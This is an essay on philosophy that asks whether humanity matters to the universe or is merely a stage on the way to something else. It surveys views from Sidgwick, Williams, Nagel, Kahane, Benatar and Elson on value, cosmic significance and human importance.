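# Does humanity matter to the universe, or is it a stage on the way to something else?

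## What the two questions ask

To ask whether humanity matters to the universe is to ask whether human life and values have any importance beyond the human point of view. The second question is whether humanity is only a passing stage whose worth lies in whatever comes after it. Both start from the thought that humans are tiny, appeared late and will probably not last long compared with stars, and that beings descended from humans or built by them may one day take their place.

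The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, according to observations from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope in Chile reported in the Simons Foundation's *New View of Nature’s Oldest Light Adds Fresh Twist to Debate* (2020). The observable universe, meaning the part whose light has had time to reach Earth, is at least 93 billion light years across, according to the European Space Agency (ESA)'s *The Universe*. ESA's *How many stars are there in the Universe?* gives a rough way to estimate the number of stars. It assumes that there are 10¹¹ to 10¹² galaxies, each with about as many stars as the Milky Way, which has 10¹¹ to 10¹². Multiplying the two gives 10²² to 10²⁴ stars. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, about one part in 46,000 of the age of the universe. If all of cosmic history were squeezed into a single year, the species would appear about eleven minutes before midnight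 on 31 December.

People drew gloomy conclusions from the size of the heavens long before anyone could measure it. In the seventeenth century, the French philosopher Blaise Pascal wrote, "The eternal silence of these infinite spaces frightens me." But concluding that we are unimportant because we are small requires a further argument, and that argument is hard to find. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2013) quotes Thomas Nagel's remark, made more than forty years earlier, that human smallness and brevity seem closely tied to the sense that life is meaningless, "but it is not clear what the connection is". Kahane thinks the connection is still unclear. Part of the difficulty is that "matters" and "placeholder" each have several senses, so two people who appear to disagree may be answering different questions.

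### Kinds of value

Intrinsic value is the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", two of the traditional phrases listed in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (Zimmerman and Bradley, 2025). Happiness is the usual example of something good in itself. Pain is the usual example of something bad in itself, since we can see what is wrong with a toothache without knowing what it leads to. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. *Do we matter in the cosmos?* (Hughes, 2017) gives the example of cash, which is just paper with ink on it until someone buys something. Many things have both kinds of value. A walk can be pleasant in itself and also good for the heart, so showing that something is useful doesn't show that its value is only instrumental.

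Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss some philosophers' proposal to keep "intrinsic" for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties, and to use "final" for the value a thing has as an end. For example, a broken antique statue that is the last of its kind is perhaps worth prizing for its own sake, and more so because it is the last. Being the last depends on what happened to the other statues, so this extra value would be final but not intrinsic. Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, uses "intrinsic value" in the broad sense, for anything valuable in itself, whatever makes it so. The broad sense is enough for most of the debate about humanity.

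A separate distinction concerns whether value depends on anyone's attitudes. Value that does not is objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains objectivity with the example of a diamond worth $1,000. The diamond would still consist of carbon if everyone believed otherwise, but it would be worth more if everyone thought it was. To call the badness of pain objective is to say that it is like the diamond's composition rather than its price. Terence Cuneo, a philosopher who defends this view of morality, holds that a fact is independent of attitudes, roughly, when a complete account of what it consists in does not include anyone's attitudes, even those that people would have in other circumstances.

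Believers in objective value hold that the badness of pain does not depend on anyone's judgment about it. Value that is objective in this sense can still be connected with minds, since pain happens in minds and whether an act was cruel usually depends on what the agent intended.

Moral realism is the view that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. A realist can say that torturing a child for fun would be wrong even if every human being who ever lived approved. Moral antirealists deny this, and they fall into three main groups, which give different accounts of a sentence such as "Stealing is wrong". Noncognitivists think the sentence doesn't make a claim that could be true or false. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer held that saying stealing money is wrong is rather like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Error theorists think the sentence does make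 a claim, but that the claim isn't true because nothing has the property of being morally wrong. Atheists take much the same view of statements about God. Non-objectivists accept that stealing really is wrong but think its wrongness depends on people, as the price of a diamond does.

Antirealism is different from the idea that nothing matters, and from the idea that every culture is right by its own standards. An error theorist who extended the theory to every kind of value would conclude that nothing matters. A non-objectivist would not, and can even claim to *know* that stealing is wrong, just as a jeweller can know what a diamond is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that relativism, on which moral truth varies from group to group, is compatible with realism. Someone might believe that different castes have different duties and also believe that this is an objective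 fact about the universe.

Whether something has intrinsic or instrumental value is a separate question from whether its value is objective. People value happiness for its own sake, but Hughes notes that this leaves open whether happiness is objectively valuable. If a patient's recovery is objectively good, then the antibiotic that cures her is objectively useful, but it is still only a means.

### What "matters to the universe" can mean

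Taken literally, "humanity matters to the universe" means that the universe cares about human beings. Few people troubled by the question believe that it does or could. Fileva, in *Is it hubris to think we matter?*, observes that a universe that cannot care is not, strictly speaking, even indifferent. Kahane, in *Is the Universe Indifferent?*, agrees that it would be odd to complain that the universe literally doesn't care, since it isn't lazy or left-handed either. He suggests that people who make this complaint are upset by a mismatch between how things go and how they ought to go: an infant's cells turn cancerous, and the laws of nature operate regardless of good and evil. Some, including Goff in *Purposeful universe*, still defend the idea that the universe might have some purpose, with or without a god.

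Another person may mean that human life has objective value, which is value that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher who denied that such value exists, understood talk of cosmic significance this way. On his reading, whether humanity matters to the universe depends on whether realists or antirealists about value are right.

Kahane thinks the worry is about humanity's importance, meaning how much difference it makes to the total value of everything in the universe. A thing's importance in this sense depends on what else is counted. Hughes illustrates this with the closure of a local hospital, which is a major event for the town, a small one for the country and hardly an event at all for the world. The patients' suffering is just as bad in each case, but it is weighed alongside more things as the view widens. Philosophers call the widest view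 the cosmic standpoint, which is an impartial assessment that leaves out nothing in the universe. The term does not imply that the universe itself has a point of view.

Hughes suspects that the feeling of insignificance has more to do with physical power. Humans cannot steer a galaxy, and after they are gone the stars will go on as before. The American philosopher Susan Wolf describes what is missing as the ability to make "a big and lasting splash". Hughes uses a weather example to show that physical effect and value are separate. A mass of warm, moist air turns a tropical storm into a hurricane, which strikes land where no person or animal lives. Meteorologists would rightly call the air mass significant because it changed what happened, even though nothing good or bad came of it for anyone.

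The answer can depend on which of these readings we use. Suppose a woman lies alone on a lifeless planet with a crushed leg. She will soon die, and sand will cover every trace of her. Does her pain matter to the universe? If the question is whether the universe cares, then on the ordinary scientific picture it does not. If the question is whether her pain is objectively bad, realists will say yes and antirealists no. If the question is whether her pain is important when everything is taken into account, the answer depends on who else exists. And if "matters" means having a lasting physical effect, her pain plainly does not matter.

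Changing the details one at a time separates the readings further:

- Let there be no other creature capable of feeling anywhere in space or time. Her pain is then the only bad thing in the universe, and by Kahane's measure it is enormously important, though no worse to undergo than before. If instead a trillion others are suffering just as badly on other worlds, her share of the total becomes minute. Neither change makes any difference to whether the badness of her pain is objective.
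- Add a god who grieves for her and does nothing. Now someone beyond the human world cares, but her leg hurts as much as it did and the sand still covers her.
- Suppose that non-objectivism is true, so that pain is bad only because of the attitudes of beings who mind it. Her pain is then not objectively bad. It could still be the worst thing there is, and Kahane argues that antirealists can compare values on a cosmic scale as readily as on a local one, much as antirealists about mathematics can still calculate the age of the universe.
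- Take the woman away and let a nearby star explode. The blast throws matter across light years of space, a far larger physical effect than any human being has ever had, and there is nobody for whom it is good or bad.

### What "placeholder" can mean

A placeholder keeps a position until its proper occupant arrives. Calling humanity a placeholder can mean that it is a temporary stage, which will end or turn into something else. It can also mean that humanity has value only as a means of producing what follows, or that human values are provisional and better ones should replace them.

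Ordinary examples show that one of these claims can be true without the others. Childhood is a temporary stage, but few parents think its whole point is to produce an adult. A child who dies at nine has had a life, and it would be grotesque to call that life an unfinished preparation. Scaffolding is both temporary and a mere means, since builders put it up for the sake of the wall and take it down when the wall stands. The foundations of a house are also a mere means, but they stay as long as the house does. A first draft of a law is provisional, but legislators can rewrite every clause without ending the legislature or the country. If the country adopts the draft for the time being, it may protect people while the rewriting goes on.

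Humanity, too, could be temporary, be a mere means, or have provisional values without the other two being true. Humans might die out in a million years, having lived well by values that needed no correction, and leave no successors. Humanity would then have been temporary, but not a mere means, and its values would not have been provisional. Alternatively, humans might survive forever as the makers and keepers of some greater kind of being, and have no worth apart from that work. They would then be a mere means but not temporary, and their values might be sound and shared by the greater beings. Or humans might discover that some of their deepest values are mistaken, as slaveholding societies were about slavery, and adopt better ones. Their old values would have been provisional, but they could carry on being human, and their lives could have been worth living all along.

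Different kinds of evidence bear on the three claims. Whether humanity will end is largely a question for astronomy and biology, and Kahane writes that even the incurably optimistic have to accept that human life will die out at some point. A forecast of extinction cannot establish that humanity was a mere means, because that is a claim about value. Kahane holds that humanity's end, whenever it comes, does not remove the intrinsic value people have already realised.

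Calling human values a draft assumes some standard by which other values would be better, and realists and antirealists disagree again about that standard. A realist can say that human values fall short of the moral truth. A non-objectivist has to find the standard somewhere else, perhaps in what people would value if they were better informed and more consistent. A thoroughgoing error theorist thinks no values are better than any others, so nothing could count as an improvement on the draft.

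Even if humanity matters to the universe, it may still be a stage on the way to something else. Kahane argues that if there is no other life in the universe, it matters greatly that beings *like* humans exist, but much less that they are human, since others just as good or much better could have evolved instead. He still thinks that humans, now that they are here, would be very hard to replace if life is rare. The British philosopher Derek Parfit left more room for replacement in a passage that Kahane quotes from the end of *On What Matters*. Parfit wrote that if there are no rational beings elsewhere, whether the existence of the universe turns out to have been worth it may depend on "us and our successors". He did not say how much of the worth would have to come from each.

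## Whether the universe offers a point of view that could judge us

When Parfit wondered whether the existence of the universe would turn out to have been worth it, he assumed that somebody could assess the universe as a whole. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick had given this kind of assessment its best-known name in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He wrote that one individual's good is no more important than any other's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The aside in brackets shows that he knew he was speaking loosely. He meant the view we take when we give our own good no extra weight just because it is ours.

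### Sidgwick's argument for impartial reasons

Sidgwick started from prudence. A prudent woman doesn't care less about a toothache just because it will come next March instead of today, though she may discount it because it might never come. She forms an idea of her good on the whole by comparing the good and bad in different moments. Sidgwick thought we form the idea of universal good in the same way, by comparing the good of different individuals.

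He thought it self-evident that a rational being should aim at good in general, not only at one part of it. It follows that I should care about another person's good as much as my own, except where it is smaller, less certain or harder for me to bring about. If I have one dose of painkiller and a stranger's pain is worse than mine, from this point of view I should hand over the dose.

Sidgwick used the argument against egoists. If an egoist claims that his happiness is good, and not merely good for him, Sidgwick can reply that an equal amount of happiness in anyone else must be just as good. But Sidgwick admitted that he had no argument to persuade an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, and makes no claim about what is good from any wider point of view. He concluded that reason supports both self-interest and impartial benevolence, and that ethics alone can't settle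 which should win when they conflict.

Sidgwick's point of view therefore provides a rule for weighing one good against another, but not a measure of humanity's importance. The rule that equal goods count equally would hold in a universe with two inhabitants or a trillion, and Sidgwick also applied it to the pleasures and pains of animals.

In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams argued that the impartiality Sidgwick wanted would split a person's outlook in two. Looking from outside, a follower of Sidgwick might approve of a mother sitting up all night with her sick child because the world contains more happiness when parents love their own children best. But the mother can't easily think of her love as a useful device while she is feeling it. Williams thought this split leads to an esoteric morality, in which only a few people understand the true justification for how everyone behaves.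 This is an objection to living by Sidgwick's standpoint, and it leaves open whether such a standpoint exists.

### Williams's denial that there is any test to fail

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), published after his death, Williams denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which humanity could be important or unimportant. He traced the idea of such a point of view to the Christian thinkers of the Renaissance. Writers in a tradition begun by the poet Petrarch praised human dignity and excellence. Martin Luther thought human beings hideously fallen and unable to save themselves, but he was sure that their fall mattered enormously because God was concerned with it. Both sides assumed that human beings have some definite measure of importance in the scheme of things.

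Williams criticized Bertrand Russell, who lamented in an early essay that humanity is brief and powerless in a pitiless universe. Russell had given up God but, according to Williams, still assumed that there is a cosmic measure of importance and rated humanity very low on it. If there is no such measure, humanity has no low rating to lament.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For humanity to be important in cosmic terms is for it to have absolute importance, meaning importance full stop and not just importance to us.
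2. God's concern for human beings would have given them absolute importance, but the idea is an illusion left over from a religious picture of the world.
3. So there is no test of cosmic significance.
4. Nobody can fail a test that does not exist, so humanity has not failed one.
5. The only point of view left from which human activities can have or lack significance is ours, and from there human lives are obviously important.

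Williams offers more of a history than a proof for the second step. He also challenges anyone who wants to keep absolute importance without God. If they say it is simply better that culture, intelligence and technology should flourish, he replies that the spread and variety of insects is as spectacular as anything in evolution. He thinks we can't make sense of its being simply better that one sort of animal should flourish, and that even if we could, it isn't clear why it should be us.

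Some utilitarians try to do without God by imagining an ideal observer, whom the American philosopher Roderick Firth described as "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". In the version that Williams discusses, the observer knows of all the suffering in the world, minds all of it equally and wants as little of it as possible. We are supposed to correct our biases by asking how things look to him. Williams thought that taking on every creature's suffering in this way, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would annihilate the planet if they could.

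This conclusion depends on the observer registering only suffering. If he also registers every pleasure, friendship and discovery, he may decide that the planet should continue to exist. People can also judge how bad something is without feeling all of it, as an epidemiologist can tell which of two epidemics was worse without grieving for each of the dead. Williams has a better point when he says that the standards by which we rank things come from human life and not from outside it. He then defends a loyalty to human beings that needs no cosmic backing.

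### The source of value and the scope of an assessment

Kahane begins his reply with the last step of Williams's argument, that if there is no objective value, human lives are still valuable because we value them. This follows if being valuable simply means being something that people care about. R. M. Hare, another Oxford philosopher, took a view of this sort. He told of a student who read Camus and concluded, in great distress, that nothing matters. Hare pointed out that to say something matters is to express concern about it, and the student plainly was concerned about some things.

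J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher who defended the error theory about morality, thought instead that when people call something good, they claim that it is objectively good. If he was right and objective value doesn't exist, then nothing is valuable. The student's concerns wouldn't make things matter, just as a fear of ghosts doesn't make ghosts real. Kahane points out that we can't tell which of these accounts of "valuable" is correct just from the absence of objective value. Williams needs the first account but doesn't argue for it.

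Kahane's main objection is that Williams conflates the source of value with the scope of an assessment. The source is whatever makes things valuable, which might be our attitudes or something independent of them. The scope is how much we take into account when we compare things. For example, a dollar is worth something only because of what people think and do, yet an economist can use dollars to add up the output of every country on Earth. Likewise, someone who believes that all value comes from human attitudes can assess a village, a continent or the whole universe. Taking the cosmic standpoint means considering everything there is, whatever the source of value.

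Kahane agrees that it sounds odd for cosmic significance to originate in the attitudes of one species on one planet, but he says antirealists already accept things that are just as odd. If pain is bad because of human attitudes, then those attitudes also explain why it was bad that a mammal died in agony millions of years before there were any people. Antirealists also don't think that the stars stop being beautiful outside the Earth's atmosphere. If they can accept this, they should have no special trouble accepting that human attitudes can give things value in distant galaxies.

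Another way to dismiss the question is to ask "To whom?", as the Cambridge philosopher Simon Blackburn does when asked whether human life is significant. A thing can be important to somebody who pays it a great deal of attention, or important for somebody whose life depends on it. Kahane thinks things can also be important from an impartial standpoint, and that to speak of such importance we only need to be able to compare the value that different things have or affect. People make such comparisons when they say a famine was a greater disaster than a flood. We can make them even if whatever is good or bad must be good or bad for some person or animal, since we can still compare how good or bad things are for all of them together.

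Kahane's comparison with antirealists about mathematics, who can still calculate, makes ranking everything in the universe by value look easier than it is. Mathematicians agree on methods of calculation, whatever they think numbers are, but there is no agreed method for comparing a galaxy full of faintly conscious, contented creatures with a small planet of poets. To make such comparisons, people have to extend their ordinary judgments with a general theory, and they usually prefer one that is simple and consistent. Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that the most natural justification for building moral theories this way assumes moral realism, and that antirealists may have no justification for it at all. If he is right, antirealists can still ask how everything in the universe ranks, but their attitudes may not determine an answer for much of it.

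Kahane's distinction nevertheless defeats the claim that the question makes no sense. If everyone's attitudes condemn torture and there is torture on a distant planet, an antirealist has every reason to count it when judging the universe. Williams is still right that the universe itself does not judge us. Any ranking of everything has to come from some creature that can value things, and another intelligent species might produce a different one. A realist would say that at most one of the two rankings is correct. Many antirealists would have to say that each is correct by the attitudes behind it, and that nothing further decides between them. People who rank things by their own values may still rank humanity low.

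### From the size of the universe to nihilism

Many people look at the night sky and conclude not only that humanity ranks low but that nothing matters at all, which is nihilism about value. Kahane argues that the size of the universe doesn't support this conclusion. He imagines that everything in existence fits inside a matchbox, or came into being five minutes ago. If a world made only of the things that science describes has no room for objective value, the matchbox universe would have none either. If objective value does exist, it would still exist in a universe infinitely large and infinitely old.

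Kahane rejects both steps of the argument that the universe is too big for anyone to have made it for our sake, so there is no God, and without God nothing has objective value. A God could have made a large universe as well as a small one, and objective value may not need a God, since some philosophers believe in objective value but not in God. The real threat to objective value is the thought that natural science has no place for such strange properties. That thought would be just as troubling to a physicist who believed the Earth was the centre of a small universe.

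#### Whether a nihilist can despair

Kahane adds that nihilism gives nobody a reason to despair, because if nothing matters, then it doesn't matter that nothing matters. Someone who is heartbroken to find that the world contains no good or bad seems to think that this is very bad.

A nihilist can answer that despair doesn't require believing that anything is bad. She may have wanted her life to matter in a way that nobody could rightly ignore, and have come to believe that it doesn't. Similarly, an atheist may be sorry that there is no God to bless her without believing that some god has refused. The same reply defends Russell against Williams, because Russell could have wished for a cosmic test without thinking that humanity had failed it. So Kahane has shown that nihilism can't justify despair, but a nihilist can still feel despair without contradicting herself.

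In a later paper, *If Nothing Matters*, Kahane predicts that believing in nihilism would do more damage than most philosophers suppose. Many of them assume that a nihilist should and would go on much as before. Kahane replies that if nothing matters, it can't be true that anyone *should* go on as before. He also thinks that people who stopped believing in value would gradually care less about things, or stop caring altogether. That would be a terrible loss if things do matter, but no loss if nihilism is true, since then nothing would be. He concludes, in the manner of Pascal's wager, that we have a practical reason not to believe in nihilism, and even not to investigate whether it is true. The argument depends on his psychological prediction and gives no evidence that nihilism is false.

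#### Elson's case that size is evidence

Luke Elson, a philosopher at the University of Reading, thinks that the old cliché about the empty heavens contains something after all. Elson (2025), in *The size of the universe against robust realism*, argues that the vastness of the universe should make us less confident that anything matters objectively. His target is robust realism, the view that there are value properties of their own special kind, which we can't reduce to anything else. Elson grants that the size of the universe doesn't directly imply that nothing matters objectively. He claims that it affects what we have reason to believe. Daily Nous' *Does the Size of the Universe Matter to Whether Anything Objectively Matters?* sets out the argument, which comes to this:

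1. Robust realism gains support because it explains our judgments about value.
2. It also has a cost, because it adds a special kind of property to the world and simpler theories are better.
3. Our judgments about value are a tiny part of all the evidence there is. In a smaller universe they would be a larger part.
4. A theory gains more support from explaining a larger part of the evidence.
5. So our judgments support robust realism less in this universe than they would in a smaller one.
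6. The size of the universe doesn't change the cost of the special properties, or anything else that counts for or against the theory.
7. So the size of the universe weakens the case for robust realism overall.

The fourth premise has some merit. Physicists would hesitate to add a new basic force to their theory if it explained only a few odd events in one village. But it is less clear that they should hesitate more each time an astronomer discovers another galaxy.

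On the usual probabilistic account of evidence, they should not. What counts on that account is how much more likely a fact is if one theory is true than if its rival is. Let R be robust realism and N its denial. Let J be our judgments about value, and S the facts about stars and empty space. The odds in favour of R, given all the facts, are:

P(R)/P(N) × P(J|R)/P(J|N) × P(S|R and J)/P(S|N and J)

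If the heavens would look the same whether or not there are special value properties, the last fraction equals 1 and doesn't change the odds, whether S describes a hundred stars or 10²⁴. Likewise, a bloody glove is not weaker evidence against a suspect because the detective also knows the height of every mountain on Earth. Elson therefore needs a different account, on which support for a theory depends on the share of the facts it explains.

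An anonymous commenter at Daily Nous raised a related objection, that nobody reasons from the whole of reality. Inquirers first select the relevant evidence and set aside most of the world, and the commenter saw no reason why the amount of evidence left should depend on distances in space. Elson replied that metaphysics of this kind aims to account for everything, so everything is in principle part of the evidence. He acknowledged that this is a major point of disagreement and that he is very uncertain how confident to be in this area. In any case, his argument would not affect other forms of moral realism, such as those that identify value with some natural property.

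### Nagel on seriousness and doubt

If size is such a poor reason for thinking that nothing matters, why do people find it so moving? Thomas Nagel offered an explanation in "The Absurd" (1971), the essay that contains his remark about smallness and the sense that life is meaningless. He began by rejecting the usual arguments that life is absurd.

One argument that life is absurd is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replied that if this is true, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. And if their mattering now isn't enough to give our lives a point, it is hard to see how their mattering in a million years would help. He also rejected the argument that our lives are absurd because they are short and our bodies are small. A life that is absurd when it lasts seventy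 years would be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever, he argued, and it would be no less absurd if we were big enough to fill the universe.

Nagel also considered the complaint that because we die, our actions have no final justification. On this view, we study to work, work to earn, and earn to eat, and then we die. He answered that many actions are justified within life and need no further justification. A headache is reason enough to take an aspirin, and if a child is reaching for a hot stove, that is reason enough to stop her.

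Nagel's account starts from ordinary absurd situations, in which there is a glaring gap between someone's aspirations and reality. For example, a man declares his love over the telephone, then finds he was talking to a recorded announcement. Nagel thought that all human lives contain a gap like this. We can't help taking our lives seriously. We plan, worry and choose, and even someone who lives only for pleasure puts effort into it. But we can also step back and look at ourselves as we might look at an ant struggling up a heap of sand. Seen this way, our aims look arbitrary, and we can defend them only by appealing to other things we already care about. Then we go back to taking our lives as seriously as before. A mouse's life isn't absurd in this way, because a mouse can't step back and look at itself.

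On this view, thinking about the size of the universe mainly helps us imagine ourselves from outside, which someone who had never heard of galaxies could also do. Nagel recommended meeting our situation with irony rather than despair, because if there is no reason to believe that anything matters, then that doesn't matter either.

It is doubtful, though, that the two sides of Nagel's clash really conflict. The man on the telephone wrongly believes that a woman is listening. A father who pulls his daughter's hand away from the stove need not hold any belief that turns out to be wrong when he steps back. He would have a reason to feel foolish if he had assumed that something outside human life backed him up, but he could act without assuming that. Nagel himself says that the father's reason was good enough as it stood. Williams would add that the outside view has no standards of its own by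 which to find the father's concern arbitrary.

Nagel anticipated something like this by comparing the absurd with scepticism about the senses. We go on trusting our eyes even though we can't prove that we aren't dreaming, but the doubt changes how we trust them. The comparison may help his critics more than him. Few people think it absurd to believe in the table in front of them just because they can't answer every doubt about it.

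### What a god would add

Theists believe that there is a point of view that takes in the whole universe, and that it is God's. Williams concedes that if God has a special concern for what happens to human beings, "there is nothing more absolute than that". A theist can also say that human life has a purpose that people didn't invent. Hughes suggests that theism is also attractive because, if prayer works, people who can't move a single star can influence a God who can.

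Nagel doubted that a place in a larger plan would give our lives meaning. He imagined us learning that humans had been bred to supply meat for creatures fond of human flesh. We would then have a purpose, but few people would find it comforting. We wouldn't know whether the lives of those who ate us had any point, and our role might give our lives meaning for them but not for us. Nagel admitted that serving God is supposed to be different, since believers hope to share in God's glory. But he thought that we can step back from any purpose, however grand, and ask what makes it worth serving.

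If God cares about human beings because their lives are valuable, then their lives were already valuable, and an atheist can believe that too. If their lives are valuable only because God cares, then their value depends on someone's attitudes and is not objective, even though that someone is God.

Kahane makes the more surprising claim that God's existence would lower our rank. Importance never depended on position, despite the common claim that science demoted humanity by moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. Dante's *Inferno* puts Satan at the centre of the Earth, and so of the universe, and believers have never located God there. If God exists, God is the most important being, and humans have negligible value beside a perfect being. Angels and other creatures might well rank between God and us, and even Satan would be more significant than we are. Kahane concludes that human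 beings could be the most important thing there is only if God does not exist and there is no rival elsewhere.

The arithmetic supports him if God's value is infinite. Adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves the total the same, so humanity would make no difference to the sum of value. A theist can object that this is the wrong comparison. On most accounts God exists whatever happens, so human actions can affect only the rest of reality, where they may still make a great difference. An unlimited God could also give each person complete attention without taking any from the others, which no human observer can do.

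The theist can add that most believers never hoped to come first, but wanted someone to care about them, as a child wants her parents' love without wanting to be the most important person in the house. Kahane himself says that most people want only not to be insignificant. A God who loved human beings would satisfy that wish, even though they would be far from the most important beings.

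## Whether humanity is important when everything in the universe is counted

Humanity would be significant if God loved it. Kahane proposes that it could also be significant without God, if humans account for much of the value in the universe. He begins with a general account of importance, which he calls the Value Impact view. On this view, a thing's importance within a domain depends on how much it changes the overall intrinsic value there, compared with the other things in the domain. The more difference it makes, the more attention and concern it deserves.

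A thing's importance depends on how it compares with the other things in a domain, which may be a career, a country or the whole universe. Ben Jonson would have been a more important Elizabethan playwright if Shakespeare had died young, even if he had written the same plays and influenced the same people.

Importance is different from goodness. Kahane counts Hitler as important because Hitler made the world so much worse. If humans were alone in the universe and filled the rest of their history with torture, they would still be important, and they would make the universe as a whole bad.

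Kahane calls his main argument the Solitary Significance argument:

1. A thing's importance in a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the overall intrinsic value there, compared with other things in the domain.
2. So a thing's cosmic importance depends on how much difference it makes to the overall intrinsic value of the entire universe, compared with other things.
3. If only one thing in the universe has intrinsic value, then the value of the universe is simply the value of that thing, which therefore makes the greatest possible difference.
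4. Life on Earth has intrinsic value.
5. So if nothing outside the Earth has intrinsic value, life on Earth is important on the cosmic scale.

"Life on Earth" is shorthand for everything good or bad about the lives of creatures that can feel, from the pains of dormice to the triumphs of human history. Nearly everyone accepts some version of the fourth premise. Even a pessimist who thinks life does more harm than good believes it has value, though negative value. The conclusion is conditional, and Kahane doesn't claim to know that the rest of the universe is empty. He also counts the whole of time, so the condition fails if anything of value lived elsewhere before the Earth formed or will live elsewhere after it is gone.

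Kahane treats overall value as the balance of good and bad, which is a problem for the third premise when the two cancel out. Suppose life on Earth contains 100 units of good and 100 of bad. The balance is zero, the same as in a universe of bare rock, so life on Earth would seem to make no difference. But it would be odd to call a planet full of joy and agony as unimportant as bare rock. It seems better to add the sizes of the goods and bads without letting them cancel, and to measure importance against that sum.

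### Humans and other animals

The argument applies to all life on Earth, including toads. To reach a conclusion about humans, Kahane adds the premise that humans and the things they can do have far greater value than other creatures. Pascal based this greater value on our ability to think, and Kant on rational agency. Many people who believe that only feelings matter still hold that intelligence gives humans a much greater capacity for well-being.

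Other animals could have more total value than humans even if each human has far more value than each toad. Kahane mentions billions of humans and trillions of other sentient beings. Suppose there are a thousand animals for every human, and each has one five-hundredth of a human's value. The animals would then have twice as much value as humanity. Kahane can still argue that humans are important because they have the power to protect other species or wipe them out. That power would make humans important even if only the living Earth as a whole had value, though their importance might lie in the harm they do.

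The South African philosopher David Benatar, who thinks life has no cosmic significance, objects that if Kahane's argument makes humans immensely significant, it must make toads impressively significant too. Kahane accepts this. If there is no life elsewhere, nothing like a toad exists beyond Earth, and he sees nothing absurd in calling toads precious.

Benatar also thinks that Kahane's view makes humans less important on Earth than in the universe, because llamas and zebras also have value on Earth. But those animals are part of the universe too. If humans have 80 of the 100 units of value on Earth and there is no value elsewhere, their share is 80 per cent on both scales.

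### Canyons that nobody has seen

A universe with no other life might still contain other value. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore once held that natural beauty has some value even if nobody ever sees it, though he thought the amount was negligible. But negligible amounts can add up. If the Grand Canyon has a little value of this kind, then so does Valles Marineris, a canyon on Mars, and so do perhaps trillions of canyons on other planets. Their total value might outweigh that of everything that has ever happened to living creatures, in which case, Kahane writes, we would have very little significance.

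Kahane finds this implausible. Few people would call it an improvement if an asteroid carved magnificent craters into the Earth and killed everything on it. He sees two ways to avoid the conclusion. One is to say that canyons have value only as things for someone to contemplate. The other is to say that the value of canyons is lexically inferior to that of sentient life, meaning that no number of canyons could outweigh it.

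Lexical ranking is an extreme solution because it implies that one moment of a snail's pleasure outweighs the beauty of all the galaxies, which people who love wild places may doubt. Someone who values canyons could instead hold that each new canyon adds less value than the one before, and that the total never exceeds some modest limit. Canyons would then reduce humanity's share of the universe's value without making it negligible.

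### Shares and losses

Benatar argues that humans could have the most value in the universe without having much. He compares this to the lifespan of the bowhead whale, which may live for two centuries or more. Even if nothing in the universe lived longer, that would not be long by cosmic standards. Kahane agrees that a lack of rivals wouldn't increase the intrinsic value of human lives. But he thinks that "much" always implies a comparison, and that if there is no value beyond the Earth, the Earth has as much value as the entire universe.

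This reply shows how little it takes to be important in Kahane's sense, since a single slug in a universe of rock would be as important as anything can be. Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, expresses this measure of significance as a thing's value divided by the value of everything in the universe. In his example, a child's torture has a significance of 1 if nothing else in the universe is good or bad. If 10,000 children are being tortured, the significance of each child's torture falls to 1/10,000, even though each child needs help as badly as a lone child would.

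The same applies to whole civilisations. Suppose the Earth holds 100 units of value and N other civilisations hold 100 units each. The total is 100(N + 1), so the Earth's share is 1/(N + 1). If life on Earth ends, the total falls to 100N, a loss of 100 units whatever N is.

| Other civilisations (N) | Earth's share of all value | Units lost if life on Earth ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 |
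| 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 9 | 10% | 100 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1 billion | about one billionth | 100 |

Kahane writes that if there are very many others, it would make little difference whether humans continue to exist. That is true of the proportions, but if our reason to prevent extinction depends on how much value we would save, it is equally strong in every row. A lifeguard has no less reason to save a drowning child because eight billion other people exist. The others would matter if she had to choose whom to rescue, but we can't help anyone in the Andromeda galaxy, so we don't have to choose between helping them and helping people on Earth.

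The result changes if the value of the universe is not a simple sum. Kahane mentions some views on which the value of a region is the average of the value in it. Losing one of ten equally valuable civilisations would then not reduce the universe's value, because the average would stay the same. This is hard to believe, since nobody would think a flood harmless if it killed everyone in one of ten equally happy villages.

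Kahane also thinks that being alone would add to our value, just as an antique statue is worth more if it is the last of its kind. If it added 50 units, the loss in the top row would be 150. But rarity is an awkward source of value for living beings. A rare stamp becomes worth more when the only other copy burns, but it would be strange to say that the lives in one civilisation became worth more because another died out. A better reason to treat the top row differently is that extinction there would leave nobody to think, love or discover anything ever again. Someone who cares whether minds exist at all, and not only how much good their lives contain, could count this as a further loss.

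The universe might also be infinite. If it contained infinitely many civilisations with 100 units each, the total would be infinite and each civilisation's share, including the Earth's, would be zero. People would still have their reason to prevent extinction. It is more sensible to compare the universes with and without the Earth place by place than to compare their totals. They are the same everywhere except on Earth, where one has 100 units more, and that is enough to make it better. Both totals are infinite, so comparing them would suggest that nothing is lost if the Earth is removed, or even if a disaster kills everyone within a billion light years.

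### Whether importance requires power

Hughes thinks that the feeling of insignificance comes from our lack of physical power, and that Kahane is wrong about its cause. He quotes Pascal and other writers who felt crushed by the size of the universe, and observes that none of them mentions other civilisations. If rivals caused the feeling, they should have been these writers' main subject. When Hughes imagines a barren universe with no one else in it, he feels no more important than before, and perhaps less. He suspects that we would feel rather pleased with ourselves if we could steer distant stars to suit our purposes.

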